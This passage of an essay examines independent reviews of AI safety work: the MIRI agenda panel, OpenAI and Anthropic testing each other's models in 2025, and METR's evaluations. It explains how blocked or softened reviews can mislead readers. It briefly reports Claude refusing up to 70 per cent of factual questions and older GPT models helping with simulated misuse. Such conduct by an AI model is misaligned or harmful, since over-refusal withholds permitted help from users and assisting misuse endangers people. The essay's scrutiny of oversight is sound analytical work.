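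So far, events have favoured the sceptical advisers. But transformative AI may still take longer than 20 years, and the agenda could have been worth a gamble in 2016 even if it was more likely than not to fail. MIRI also gave up on most technical research, so its change of direction isn't evidence that Agent Foundations in particular was a mistake. The case is still useful because MIRI did not choose the panel. If MIRI had picked reviewers who shared its forecasts, they would probably have endorsed the agenda, and checking the mathematics would not have revealed any error in those forecasts.

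In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published their findings on the same day in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

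These are real criticisms, and like Los Alamos and Livermore, the companies had the expertise and their own tests. But they learned little about each other's secrets, because each tested models that customers could already use and neither shared its training methods or research plans. The exchange was also voluntary and depended on a strained relationship. Weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over its terms of service, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing. A company that expects its rival to test its models again and publish the results has some reason to soften its own criticism.

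None of these reviews began with a closed group asking outsiders to attack its research agenda. The funder commissioned the MIRI review, METR examined Anthropic's case about particular models, and the two companies tested finished products. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team came closest, since its job was to criticise the company's argument, but its members were employees and they too were reviewing the safety of existing models.

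### Reviews that readers never see

A group that expects a bad review may never ask for one, and there may be no record of the question it avoided. A review's limited scope can also leave questions unexamined. METR was at least able to list what OpenAI had left out of the Hugging Face investigation, so readers know that those questions remain open.

A company can also commission a review and then block it. Suppose companies commission ten reviews, three of them hostile, and block two of the hostile ones. Readers then see one hostile review in eight, when the true figure is three in ten. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review in early 2026, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if the review never appeared. Korbak's and Balesni's experience suggests why an evaluator without that permission might hesitate to mention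 a blocked report.

Pressure leaves the least trace when it leads reviewers to soften their findings before release. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what the company had removed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, replied that it had removed some details of its answers to METR's checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said that none of these removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His list is useful, but it covers only what OpenAI took out, and no such list can include what a reviewer left out of a first draft to avoid trouble.
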